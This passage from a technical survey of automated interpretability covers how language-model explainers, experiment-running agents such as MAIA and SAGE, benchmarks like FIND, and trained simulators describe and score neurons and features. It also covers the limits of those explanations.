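Lee and colleagues compared prompts on 19 of the puzzles. They used a text-embedding model to turn each generated explanation and the true one into vectors, then measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. With OpenAI's prompt, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.842 and GPT-4 averaged 0.856. The shorter prompt raised these averages to 0.850 and 0.866. Lee and colleagues describe the improvements as on the edge of statistical significance.

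These high numbers are similarity scores, so they don't mean that GPT-4 solved 86% of the puzzles. On the same measure, GPT-3.5's explanations of randomly chosen GPT-2 neurons had an average similarity of 0.817 to OpenAI's published ones, most of which were poor. Embeddings of short phrases about what a neuron responds to are probably similar whatever the phrases describe. The test is also small, at nineteen puzzles, and its designers chose patterns that people can put into words, while real neurons may not respond to such patterns.

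### What later pipelines changed

OpenAI released the explanations, the scores and the code, and the dataset became a standard baseline. Lee and colleagues compared their prompts against it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the explanations and found that even the most confident ones were often wrong.

Later pipelines kept the basic procedure but changed parts of it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, highlighted the most active tokens in ordinary text instead of listing token–activation pairs. It estimated that explaining 1.5 million dictionary features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) also explained dictionary features instead of neurons and proposed new ways to score the explanations. Choi and colleagues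 combined their fine-tuned explainer and simulator with best-of-k sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several candidate descriptions.

*NeuronScope* (2026) drops the assumption that a neuron should have a single description, and uses several cooperating model agents to refine its explanations against real activations. It criticises earlier methods for lacking this feedback loop. That's a bit unfair to the OpenAI team, whose revision step already showed GPT-4 how the neuron responded to the counterexamples GPT-4 had generated, though it still produced only one explanation per neuron.

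The original method is still in use on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the internals of models. Its *oai_token-act-pair* option runs OpenAI's default prompts with newer explainers such as GPT-4o, including on dictionary features of Google's Gemma models.

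## Agents that run experiments, and test functions with known answers

Real neurons have no known correct descriptions to check automated ones against. OpenAI's neuron puzzles had known answers, but there were only 19 of them. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built *FIND*, a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions whose behavior they knew in advance. They also tried using an agent as the describer, meaning a language model that can run code, look at the results and decide what to try next, instead of captioning a fixed set of examples.

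### What the benchmark contains

The describer can't see inside a function. It can only submit inputs and read the outputs.

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | multiply by a constant and add another |
| String | 1,000 | reverse a word, then replace one of its letters |
| Concept neuron | 200 | rate how closely a word relates to plants and botany |
| Relation | 75 | give the capital of a country |

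The concept neurons are the most similar to real ones. Each prompts Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to answer 1 if a word relates to a certain concept and 0 if it doesn't. The neuron's output is p₁/(p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities Vicuna gives to 1 and 0, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.75. Sixty of the concept neurons respond to either of two concepts, to imitate polysemantic neurons. The outputs averaged 0.85 on words that people had listed for a concept and 0.08 on words listed for other concepts. The known answers are therefore good but not perfect descriptions of the neurons, because the outputs depend on how Vicuna classifies words.

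Schwettmann and colleagues deliberately made some functions harder. They added random noise to the outputs of about 15% of the numeric functions. They corrupted another 15% by overwriting each function's outputs on part of its input range with values close to its overall average. The overwritten part is often an interval only 5 to 20 wide, while inputs run from −128 to 128. Relations can have gaps too. For example, one capital-city function returns "undefined" for every country in Asia.

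For a numeric function g written by the describer to imitate the true function f, the error is

normalized error = average of (f(x) − g(x))² / average of f(x)²

and anything below 0.1 counts as a success. For string functions, the describer's code has to produce exactly the right output on test words. Descriptions in English get a multiple-choice test. A judge model reads the description and three input–output pairs, one of which comes from the true function, and picks the pair that fits best. Guessing would give a score of about 0.33. For relations with a hole, two of the ten questions are about the hole, so a describer that misses it completely can still get the other eight right.

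### One function, query by query

One of the numeric functions is

f(x) = −4.5 × tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so f starts at 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and levels off at 0.7. GPT-4, acting as the agent, first tested the edges and the middle of the range and got 9.7 at −128, 9.69995 at 0 and 0.7 at 128. Next it tried six more values and found 9.7 at −50 and 0.7 at 50. Since the change had to be somewhere in between, it ran the function on every whole number from −50 to 50. The outputs included 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8.

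These experiments are sensible and locate the drop almost exactly, but GPT-4 misread the results. It reported that the function drops between −6 and 0, even though its first query had returned 9.69995 at 0, and it wrote code that returns 0.7 for every positive number.

The scoring rule doesn't catch this mistake. On the whole numbers from −128 to 128, the normalized error of GPT-4's code is about 0.04, well under the limit. The code is badly wrong on only about ten of the 257 inputs, so the average hardly changes. Code that ignores a narrow corrupted interval can pass for the same reason.

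GPT-4 did better on a concept neuron for road transport. The first words it tested included "car", which scored 0.98, and "cat", "tree" and "house", which scored almost zero. It then tried other vehicles and found high values for "bus" and "motorcycle", middling ones for "bicycle" and "scooter", and nearly zero for "boat" and "helicopter". Its answer, "ground transportation vehicles", was close but too broad, because "train" had scored only 0.13, which should have suggested road vehicles.

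### Exemplars first, then experiments

Schwettmann and colleagues compared the agent with a describer that could run no experiments. It received ten inputs with their outputs, two related to the function and eight unrelated. The paper labels this condition MILAN, but it uses the same language models as the agent, not MILAN's image captioner. In a third condition, the agent saw the ten examples and then ran its own experiments. These are the scores on the multiple-choice test:

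| Function type | Model | Agent alone | Examples only | Examples, then agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept neurons | Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Concept neurons | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Concept neurons | GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations | Llama-2-70b | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Relations | GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Relations | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

On concept neurons, giving GPT-4 two relevant words helped far more than letting it run experiments, and doing both was no better than giving it the words alone. The agents tended to start with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help find a neuron that responds to arachnids or to *The New York Times*. On relations, experiments did help once GPT-4 had relevant examples to start from, raising its score from 0.74 to 0.92. For real neurons, a search through a large dataset can supply these examples.

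The agent's code succeeded on 33% of numeric functions with GPT-4, 12% with GPT-3.5 and at most 1% with Llama-2. GPT-4's code for string functions was exactly right only 23% of the time, although its English descriptions of them scored 0.82 on the less strict multiple-choice test. Llama-2 often made up a function's output without running it. The GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It usually got the general shape right but missed local irregularities, such as a small corrupted region. In a real network, such an irregularity could be a bias against some group that is rare in the training data.

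### MAIA's loop

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave an agent called MAIA real neurons from image networks to study. MAIA combines GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images as well as text, with a library of Python functions. One function runs the network on any images MAIA chooses and returns the neuron's activation on each image, with the most active region highlighted.

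The other functions help MAIA prepare and record experiments. The exemplar tool finds the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from prompts that MAIA writes, and InstructPix2Pix changes one thing in a picture. MAIA can also ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which has no record of the earlier experiments, to describe the highlighted regions. This is meant to keep MAIA's expectations from biasing the description. A log keeps results for later rounds.

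In each round, GPT-4V lists several hypotheses about the neuron, writes a program to test them, and revises the list after seeing the results. When it is confident, it stops and writes a description and a short label.

The value of this is easiest to see on a neuron whose behavior is known. Rott Shaham and colleagues built one that responds to grass only when there is also a dog in the picture. A run on it could go like this (the steps are invented, but the responses follow from how the neuron works):

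1. The exemplar tool returns pictures of dogs on lawns, with the grass highlighted. MAIA's hypotheses are "grass", "grass near animals" and "grass near dogs".
2. MAIA generates an empty lawn, a horse in a meadow, a dog on a beach and a dog on a lawn. Only the last picture activates the neuron, which rules out "grass" and "grass near animals".
3. MAIA edits that picture with the instruction "replace the dog with a cat". The activation disappears, and MAIA settles on "grass near dogs".

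The exemplars in the first step fit all three hypotheses, so a captioner like MILAN would have to guess. MAIA ran similar tests on real neurons. It made images of a bowtie on a pet and on a child, to see whether the wearer mattered, and an image of a horse with antelope horns.

### Comparing MAIA with MILAN and experts

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three networks. Eight human researchers used the same tools to describe a quarter of these neurons. They typically took seven rounds per neuron, and up to 39 for the hard ones.

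The first test measured how well each description predicts the neuron's response to new pictures. For every description, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven that shouldn't. The prompts from MILAN, MAIA and the experts went into one pool of 42. Another copy of GPT-4 then read each description and picked the seven prompts from the pool that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least. Pooling the prompts helps to expose incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but the description mentions only trains, GPT-4 may pick a dog picture as one that shouldn't activate it. DALL-E 3, another image generator, drew the pictures. The table shows the average activation on pictures that should activate the neuron, and includes CLIP-Dissect, the word-matching method from 2022:

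| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA clearly beats MILAN, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, is much less impressive on models other than DINO. When Rott Shaham and colleagues rescaled the activations so that no neuron could dominate the average, MAIA led by 1.63 to 1.55 on ResNet-152 and by 1.90 to 1.89 on CLIP.

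They describe MAIA as often on par with the experts, which seems a bit generous. The near-tie on DINO may be an averaging error. Weighting the paper's separate results for each layer by the number of neurons reproduces MAIA's 1.93 but gives about 2.75 for the experts. The experts also did better when crowd workers had to use the descriptions. Each worker read one and chose which of four sets of photographs activated the neuron strongly, so guessing would be right 25% of the time:

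| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons like the grass one to test descriptions against known answers. An object detector looks for a concept that the experimenters name, such as "stripes", and its confidence serves as the activation. Some neurons respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another is present. Crowd workers compared pairs of descriptions with the true label. They preferred MAIA's to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. MAIA did better here than on real neurons, but the synthetic ones respond only to things a detector can find from a short phrase. Real neurons may respond to edges, or to the spoke pattern that flowers share with bicycle wheels.

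### Removing spurious features and looking for bias

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to repair a classifier. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognize four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed nearly always appeared against the same kind of background, such as snow or jungle. Its accuracy was 73.1% on test pictures that paired the breeds and backgrounds differently. They picked the 50 most informative neurons in the final layer and asked MAIA which ones responded to a breed regardless of its background. MAIA chose 22, and they trained a simple classifier on those alone.

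| Neurons used | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 candidates | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 70.5% |
| Chosen from GPT-4V captions of exemplars | 23 | 69.0% |
| Chosen from MILAN captions | 23 | 78.6% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |
| Chosen statistically, using balanced data | 22 | 86.5% |

This is the best evidence that the experiments are worth running. When GPT-4V, the model inside MAIA, only captioned exemplars, the selection was no better than a random one. With experiments, it came close to a method that had pictures with balanced backgrounds, which MAIA never saw. However, the result comes from only one network and one artificial dataset.

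Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA for a more exploratory search for bias. They treated the classifier's score for one ImageNet class as if it were a neuron and asked MAIA to find pictures of that class with low scores. MAIA found broad groups of images on which the classifier did worse, but for some classes, such as flagpoles, it found no difference. Without a check on real photographs, a low score might only mean that the image generator produced a strange picture.

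### Where MAIA goes wrong

MAIA sometimes settles on a description too early. In one run, it generated an underwater picture that activated the neuron more than any exemplar had, then stopped experimenting and wrote a description that fitted that one picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and think people still need to supervise MAIA. The prompt may be part of the cause, because it instructs GPT-4V to revise its hypotheses only when new images produce higher activations than before. But a low activation can be the best evidence against a hypothesis, as with the empty lawn.

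MAIA's tools cause other errors. Stable Diffusion may draw a flag when the prompt asks for a flagpole without one, and InstructPix2Pix may remove the wrong object or change the whole picture. MAIA then draws a conclusion from images that don't show what it asked for. When Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion, its score on the prediction test rose from 3.56 to 4.64 on ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 on CLIP, but fell slightly on DINO. They conclude that MAIA is limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them. But DALL-E 3 also drew the test pictures, so part of the gain may come from using the same generator for both the experiments and the test.

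The agent's performance also depends on which model runs it. Two free alternatives to GPT-4V, LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro, tended to caption the pictures instead of updating their hypotheses. Gemini once reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that it had never generated.

Later projects have used newer models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's code, can run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and lets the agent reuse results from earlier programs. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts and makes it conclude after 25 rounds.

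### Agents for language models

Experiments are easier with text because the agent can write test sentences itself, without an image generator. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to explain dictionary features in three language models. It starts with four possible explanations based on a feature's exemplars. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature, measures the activation, then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another text.

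One feature in Qwen3-4b had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the explanation to the ending of "can't". A feature in Gemma 2 responded to locks in program code but not to "He turned the lock on the door". The exemplars alone might never have revealed either limit, because they include only texts that activate the feature.

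Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-pass explanations from Neuronpedia's pipeline, also written by GPT-5. They measured how often a text written from the explanation activated the feature, and how well the explanation predicted activations on other text. Averaged over the twelve layers they tested, SAGE scored 0.59 on the first measure, compared with 0.30 for the one-pass explanations, and 0.71 on the second, compared with 0.64. SAGE works towards a goal close to the first measure while it runs, so the smaller gain on the second is probably a better guide to how much the explanations improved.

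In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a similar loop and also ran it on MLP neurons in transformers whose weights are mostly zero. Their agent tests each hypothesis on 12 texts that should activate the unit and 12 matched controls, ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, and revises them up to four times. A revised hypothesis ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

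Those win rates don't show that revising helps, because they compare one original hypothesis with as many as four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Individual cases are more persuasive. For example, one feature's first label was about knowledge and troubleshooting in technology, and the revisions correctly added that the text was informal French.

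### Does the agent find the answer or remember it?

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues are more skeptical in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), even though one of them, Rott Shaham, co-led MAIA. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. In the best-known example, GPT-2 has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Most components in these circuits are attention heads, the parts of an attention block that move information between tokens. The agent proposes three to five hypotheses about a component, runs experiments, and repeats.

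On six tasks from published research, the agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the human ones. But Claude did about as well in a single pass, working from a fixed set of experimental results with no way to ask for more. Haklay and colleagues suggest this may be because comparing explanations with human ones ignores how a system reached its answer.

They also found that Claude had memorized at least one of the answers. It could list the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and their roles without any experiments. To see how much this mattered, they scrambled the experimental results by varying amounts. Performance dropped sharply once the results were more than 70% noise, so the systems did rely on the evidence. With less noise, performance hardly changed, which could mean that Claude remembered the answer or could still read the results.

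The human answers weren't fully reliable either. Earlier researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that doesn't rely on human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping by function should put interchangeable heads together. On this measure, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the one-pass system between −0.09 and 0.02. Both beat random grouping, but the agent again had no clear advantage over the one-pass system. The measure tests only the grouping, not whether the descriptions are right. FIND's functions can be used to test descriptions against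 known answers, and new ones generated from its code would be hard to memorize, but they are much simpler than a circuit.

### The cost of many turns

Agents have so far described small samples of neurons or features. MAIA covered 100 neurons per network. SAGE covered ten features per layer, which Han and colleagues chose to keep the computation feasible. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini but only 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. Rott Shaham and colleagues mention prohibitive costs and rate limits for the commercial models.

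Haklay and colleagues' agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. At that rate, the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B would take about two million rounds and 6.5 million tool calls, or twice that with a separate run for each polarity. The rounds for one neuron can't run in parallel, because each experiment depends on the last result, and the model has to process a growing record each round. Transluce's 4.6 cents per neuron would not have paid for a long investigation by a frontier model of that time.

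## Generating candidate descriptions for every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B

Running experiments on every neuron of a chat model was too expensive, so Choi and colleagues used a cheaper method. Their explainer wrote a one-line description of a neuron from a handful of its exemplars. It did this 25 times with slightly different prompts, and they kept the description with the highest simulation score. With two polarities for each of the 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), this produced 917,504 descriptions, chosen from about 23 million candidates.

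### Where the exemplars come from

Llama learned from web text before Meta trained it to chat, so Choi and colleagues collected exemplars from both web text and chats. They took them from all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains about a million chatbot conversations, and from a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

Each sequence is at most 95 tokens long. The first 30 tokens are the standard opening of a Llama chat, which gives the model's knowledge cutoff and a date and marks the start of the user's message. For a conversation, Choi and colleagues kept the first 95 tokens, including this opening. For a web page, they took 65 consecutive tokens from a random place on the page and put this opening in front, so Llama processed the web text as if a user had typed it.

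They divided the sequences into three equal splits, each with as many web excerpts as chats. The exemplars for writing descriptions come from the training split, and the other two are for testing. If each conversation appears once, each split has only about 333,000 web excerpts, or 22 million tokens, so most of the 10 billion tokens would have gone unused.

To find a neuron's positive exemplars, Choi and colleagues ranked sequences by the neuron's highest activation on any single token, and for negative exemplars they ranked by the lowest. Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 3.2 and 0.4 on one short text and 1.5, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5 on another. The first text ranks higher for positive exemplars because of the 3.2, although the neuron's average activation is higher on the second. A neuron that stays moderately active through a whole passage may therefore have exemplars that show only its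 brief spikes.

### What the explainer reads

The explainer's prompt contains instructions, one solved example from OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles, and 10 to 20 exemplars. Choi and colleagues show running text with double curly brackets around the most active tokens, whereas Bills and colleagues had listed every token with its activation. An exemplar for the reinforcement-learning neuron might read "hyperparameters in {{Q}}-{{learning}}". The activation threshold for brackets varies so that each prompt has at least three highlighted tokens.

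This layout is cheaper as well as easier to read. Lee and colleagues, who had tried a similar one, point out that token–activation pairs take four times as many tokens as the text itself. That difference matters a lot at this scale, since GPT-4o-mini processed 50.8 billion tokens and generated 595 million to write the final descriptions, or about 2,200 tokens in and 26 out per candidate. This step cost $15,951, about three quarters of the total.

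The brackets don't show how strong an activation is. If "Toronto" and "Paris" both get brackets for the invented Canadian-cities neuron, the prompt doesn't show the explainer that the neuron activates more strongly on "Toronto". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* avoids this by listing the strengths after each excerpt. The missing numbers may not matter much in practice, though. When Lee and colleagues added activation values to a prompt with brackets and a list of active tokens, GPT-3.5's average simulation score fell from 0.207 to 0.197, and GPT-4's rose only from 0.168 to 0.172.

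Llama's tokenizer also causes a minor problem. It splits some characters across several tokens, so putting brackets around part of a character can produce nonsense in the prompt.

### Changes that made the descriptions worse

Choi and colleagues tested their bracketed prompt on GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning the model. Going back to token–activation pairs lowered the average simulation score on 2,000 random neurons. They suspect that the numbers break up the text and make it hard for the explainer to read. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because they had trained the simulator on descriptions from the bracketed prompt, so they repeated it on 100 neurons with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator. The pairs scored lower again.

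The advantage may be limited to weaker explainers like GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues' bracketed prompt, like their shorter one, helped GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4.

Adding more solved examples also lowered the scores. Choi and colleagues guess that the explainer's descriptions are more varied when it has fewer examples to imitate, so one is more likely to be good. They admit that this doesn't explain why a single example was also better when they sampled only one description per neuron. Perhaps extra examples push the explainer towards the kinds of patterns that people invent for puzzles, but the experiment doesn't test this.

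They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the explainer reasons step by step before answering. This lowered the scores too, and they again suspect a loss of variety. They wrote two new solved examples for this prompt, while the normal one had 19 puzzles available, so the examples may be partly responsible. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that chain-of-thought brought no significant gain for dictionary features and took much more computing time. These results are not very strong evidence against reasoning in general, because the explainers, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, are not modern reasoning models.

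### Five guesses about one neuron

Best-of-k sampling only helps if the k candidates differ. To encourage variety, Choi and colleagues changed three things from prompt to prompt: the number of exemplars, which ones they chose from the pool, and the solved example. The fine-tuned explainer that wrote the final descriptions no longer needed a solved example, so only the number and choice of exemplars changed.

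They illustrate the method with the positive side of neuron 8883 in layer 31, or L31/N8883. Its exemplars include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian answer about data sets, a bug report for the Fedora operating system and an Italian passage about black holes. Here are the explainer's five candidates, slightly shortened:

| Candidate description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| specific delimited terms, especially technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
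| tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The winning description fits all four texts. The notice contains "ABLE", the bug report "NOTABUG", the Italian passage "stabilito" and the Russian answer "наборов", which begins with the Cyrillic letters for "nab". The candidate about capital letters is partly right but doesn't cover the lowercase and Cyrillic cases. The one about stability seems to have been guessed from the meaning of words like "stable", but the neuron responds to their spelling. "Delimited terms" probably refers to the curly brackets, which are part of the prompt and unrelated to the neuron.

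With only one description, the score would have depended mostly on luck. Picking one of these five at random gives an average score of 0.25. The average rises to 0.45 for the better of two random picks, 0.61 for the best of three and 0.74 for the best of four, and the best score among all five is 0.86.

If the explainer has a one-in-five chance of finding the right pattern on each attempt, 25 attempts will almost certainly include it (1 − 0.8²⁵ = 99.6%). If the chance is one in fifty, 25 attempts will include it only 40% of the time, and 50 attempts 64% of the time. More attempts don't help if the explainer can't produce the pattern.

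Keeping only one candidate makes less sense for a polysemantic neuron. Each prompt shows different exemplars, so two candidates may correctly describe different things that the neuron responds to. The agents in *NeuronScope* instead split broad explanations into simpler parts and group the parts into separate meanings.

### How much more samples help

Choi and colleagues measured the average score of the best of k descriptions for 2,000 random neurons, both polarities, with the original GPT-4o-mini as explainer. The scores rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and closely followed a power law. A power law that levels off can be written as

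average score = S − a × k^(−b)

where S is the asymptote, the value that the curve approaches but never reaches, and a and b are positive numbers that set the size of the remaining gap and how quickly it shrinks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 0.7, a is 0.3 and b is 0.5. One sample then gives an average score of 0.40, four give 0.55, 25 give 0.64 and 100 give 0.67. Every time k quadruples, the gap to 0.7 halves. Going from 1 sample to 4 raises the score by 0.15, while going from 25 to 100 raises it by only 0.03 and requires 75 more descriptions per polarity.

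Choi and colleagues fitted the curve to the scores for up to 25 samples and found that it predicted the scores for 26 to 50 well. Someone could therefore test a few thousand neurons and estimate how much more sampling would improve the scores for the rest. Predicting new scores is also a better test of the curve than matching the scores used to fit it. Still, this test only doubles the number of samples, and different curves could agree up to 50 samples and diverge after that.

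The asymptote estimates the average score that this explainer would approach with unlimited samples, given this prompt, simulator and set of test texts. It is not a limit on how well anyone can describe these neurons. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own best descriptions, the asymptote rose, even on neurons that were not in the fine-tuning data, so the lower asymptote was at least partly due to the explainer. The curve also measures only simulation score, so if the simulator gives high scores to some odd wording, drawing more samples will find more of it.

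### What the exemplars leave out

Other researchers still use these descriptions. For example, *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) used them to study how the model handles ethical questions. In such studies, the model processes new prompts, and a neuron may be active for reasons that aren't evident in its exemplars.

Choi and colleagues chose top exemplars because earlier work had learned a lot from them, but this leaves out moderate activations, which can matter too. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* measured the effect of this choice for dictionary features. Explanations written from top examples were concise and worked well for ruling out texts that didn't activate the feature, but worked less well for identifying texts that activated it weakly. Examples from the whole range gave better average scores but sometimes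 made the explanations too broad to be useful. Taking exemplars from the whole range would therefore involve a trade-off for Llama's neurons too.

Weak activations can also have a different meaning from strong ones. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied how units in a smaller Llama model respond to news stories. For technology stories, unit 1525 responded to articles about computer chips near the middle of its activation range, and to a mix of technology and business near the top, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi hotspots. An explainer given only the top texts might describe a unit for the technology business and miss the chips. These units are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, and the study used only four news categories, so it isn't clear how common this is among the neurons that Transluce described. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural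 Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) gives a similar example from image models, in which mid-range images revealed a known bias that the top images did not.

The sequences are also very short, with only 65 tokens, or roughly 50 English words, after the chat opening. No exemplar could show that a neuron responds when the model contradicts something from ten messages earlier. Many tokens have even less context, because an active token can come near the start of an excerpt. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, a separate collection for the previous Llama model, uses 64-token snippets but puts the active token in the middle, so there is always some text before it.

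Some results for dictionary features suggest how much the length and choice of text can matter. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that 15% of the features in a large SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B never fired in 10 million tokens of web text, cut into 256-token pieces. Only 5% never fired when the pieces were 1,024 tokens long, and only 1% when the 256-token pieces came from a different collection, closer to Gemma's training data. When a feature never fires, the lack of evidence is obvious. It's harder to notice for a Llama neuron, which always has some highest activations, so the pipeline will write a description even if the corpus lacks the texts that would activate the neuron most.

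A corpus can also suggest a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated units in BERT, an older language model from Google. In questions from the website Quora, unit 221 seemed to respond to people asking what songs meant. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

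These units are coordinates of BERT's final output, so the problem may be less severe for MLP neurons. Choi and colleagues' mix of chats and web pages also offers some protection, but both kinds of text are ranked together. If a neuron activates slightly more strongly on chats, its web examples can drop out of the top of the list entirely. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* recommends choosing the dataset carefully or checking explanations on several datasets. Choi and colleagues' test splits don't provide that check, because they come from the same mix as the exemplars. A fairly easy first step would be to rank the chats and web pages separately and compare the two descriptions.

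## Choosing descriptions with a trained simulator

To choose among their roughly 23 million candidate descriptions, Choi and colleagues tested each one on 25 texts, so a simulator had to process about 573 million description-text pairs. They found OpenAI's prompted simulator too slow for this, even in its faster "all at once" version.

Simulation costs more with a prompted model than with a small trained one, partly because a model that works only from a prompt has to be large to predict activations well. A Llama with 70 billion parameters needs about nine times as much computation per token as one with 8 billion. OpenAI's prompt is also long, with solved examples and a placeholder for every token. Choi and colleagues paid $5,174 for simulation with a small trained model. A prompted 70B model would probably have cost them well over $100,000.

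### A number at every token

The simulator that Choi and colleagues fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes a much shorter input. In one training example, the input consists of the description "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" and the text "Submissions are due September 1st", each under a heading. The input doesn't need solved examples because the simulator learned the task in training.

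Llama splits that text into eight tokens. At each one, an ordinary language model outputs probabilities for the next token, so at "due" it might give a high probability to "September". The simulator is instead trained to predict the neuron's real activation at the current token, rescaled and rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10, which might be 7 at "due". Training counts errors only on the tokens of the text, not the description. After training, the simulator predicts the activations for all eight tokens in a single pass.

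The description has to come first because each of Llama's predictions can depend only on the text that precedes it. For the same reason, neither the simulator's prediction at "due" nor the real neuron's activation there can depend on the later word "September".

### Training on random descriptions, then on good ones

Ideally, the simulator would learn from accurate descriptions paired with real activations. But accurate descriptions are expensive to write by hand, and selecting them automatically would have required the simulator that Choi and colleagues were trying to build, so they trained two simulators, one after the other.

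For the first, they took 2,000 random neurons and added 109 with descriptions mentioning special tokens. Each neuron had two polarities, with 25 texts per polarity, for a total of 105,450 texts. They paired each text with a random candidate description of the neuron, regardless of quality, so many of the pairs must have been misleading. If the training set included L31/N8883, the neuron that responds to "ab", the simulator could have been trained on its activity on "NOTABUG" paired with the description about stability and reliability. Training ran for 1,500 steps of 64 examples, slightly less than one pass through the data.

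This first simulator only had to be good enough to rank descriptions. Choi and colleagues drew 2,000 new neurons, used it to find the best candidate description for each polarity, and paired that description with five of the 25 texts. They trained the second simulator on these pairs for 650 steps of 32 examples each, so it learned from better descriptions than the first one had. They don't report how much the second round helped, but they used the second simulator to choose every description in the released database.

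The 109 extra neurons relate to a problem with the chat format. Llama uses special tokens to mark the start of a text, the beginning and end of each speaker's label, and the end of each message. Some neurons respond to these markers, so the explainer names them in its descriptions. The simulator shares Llama's tokenizer, which converts a marker's name into the marker itself, and at first it couldn't score such descriptions. Choi and colleagues added four new tokens to the simulator's vocabulary, one for each marker, and substituted them wherever a marker appeared in the input. The simulator hadn't been trained on these tokens before, which is presumably why they included enough neurons whose descriptions mention them.

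### Twenty strong texts and five random ones

The 25 scoring texts come from the validation split, which the explainer never sees. Twenty are the neuron's strongest exemplars in that split and five are random. The random texts are included to penalize broad descriptions, as in OpenAI's top-and-random scoring.

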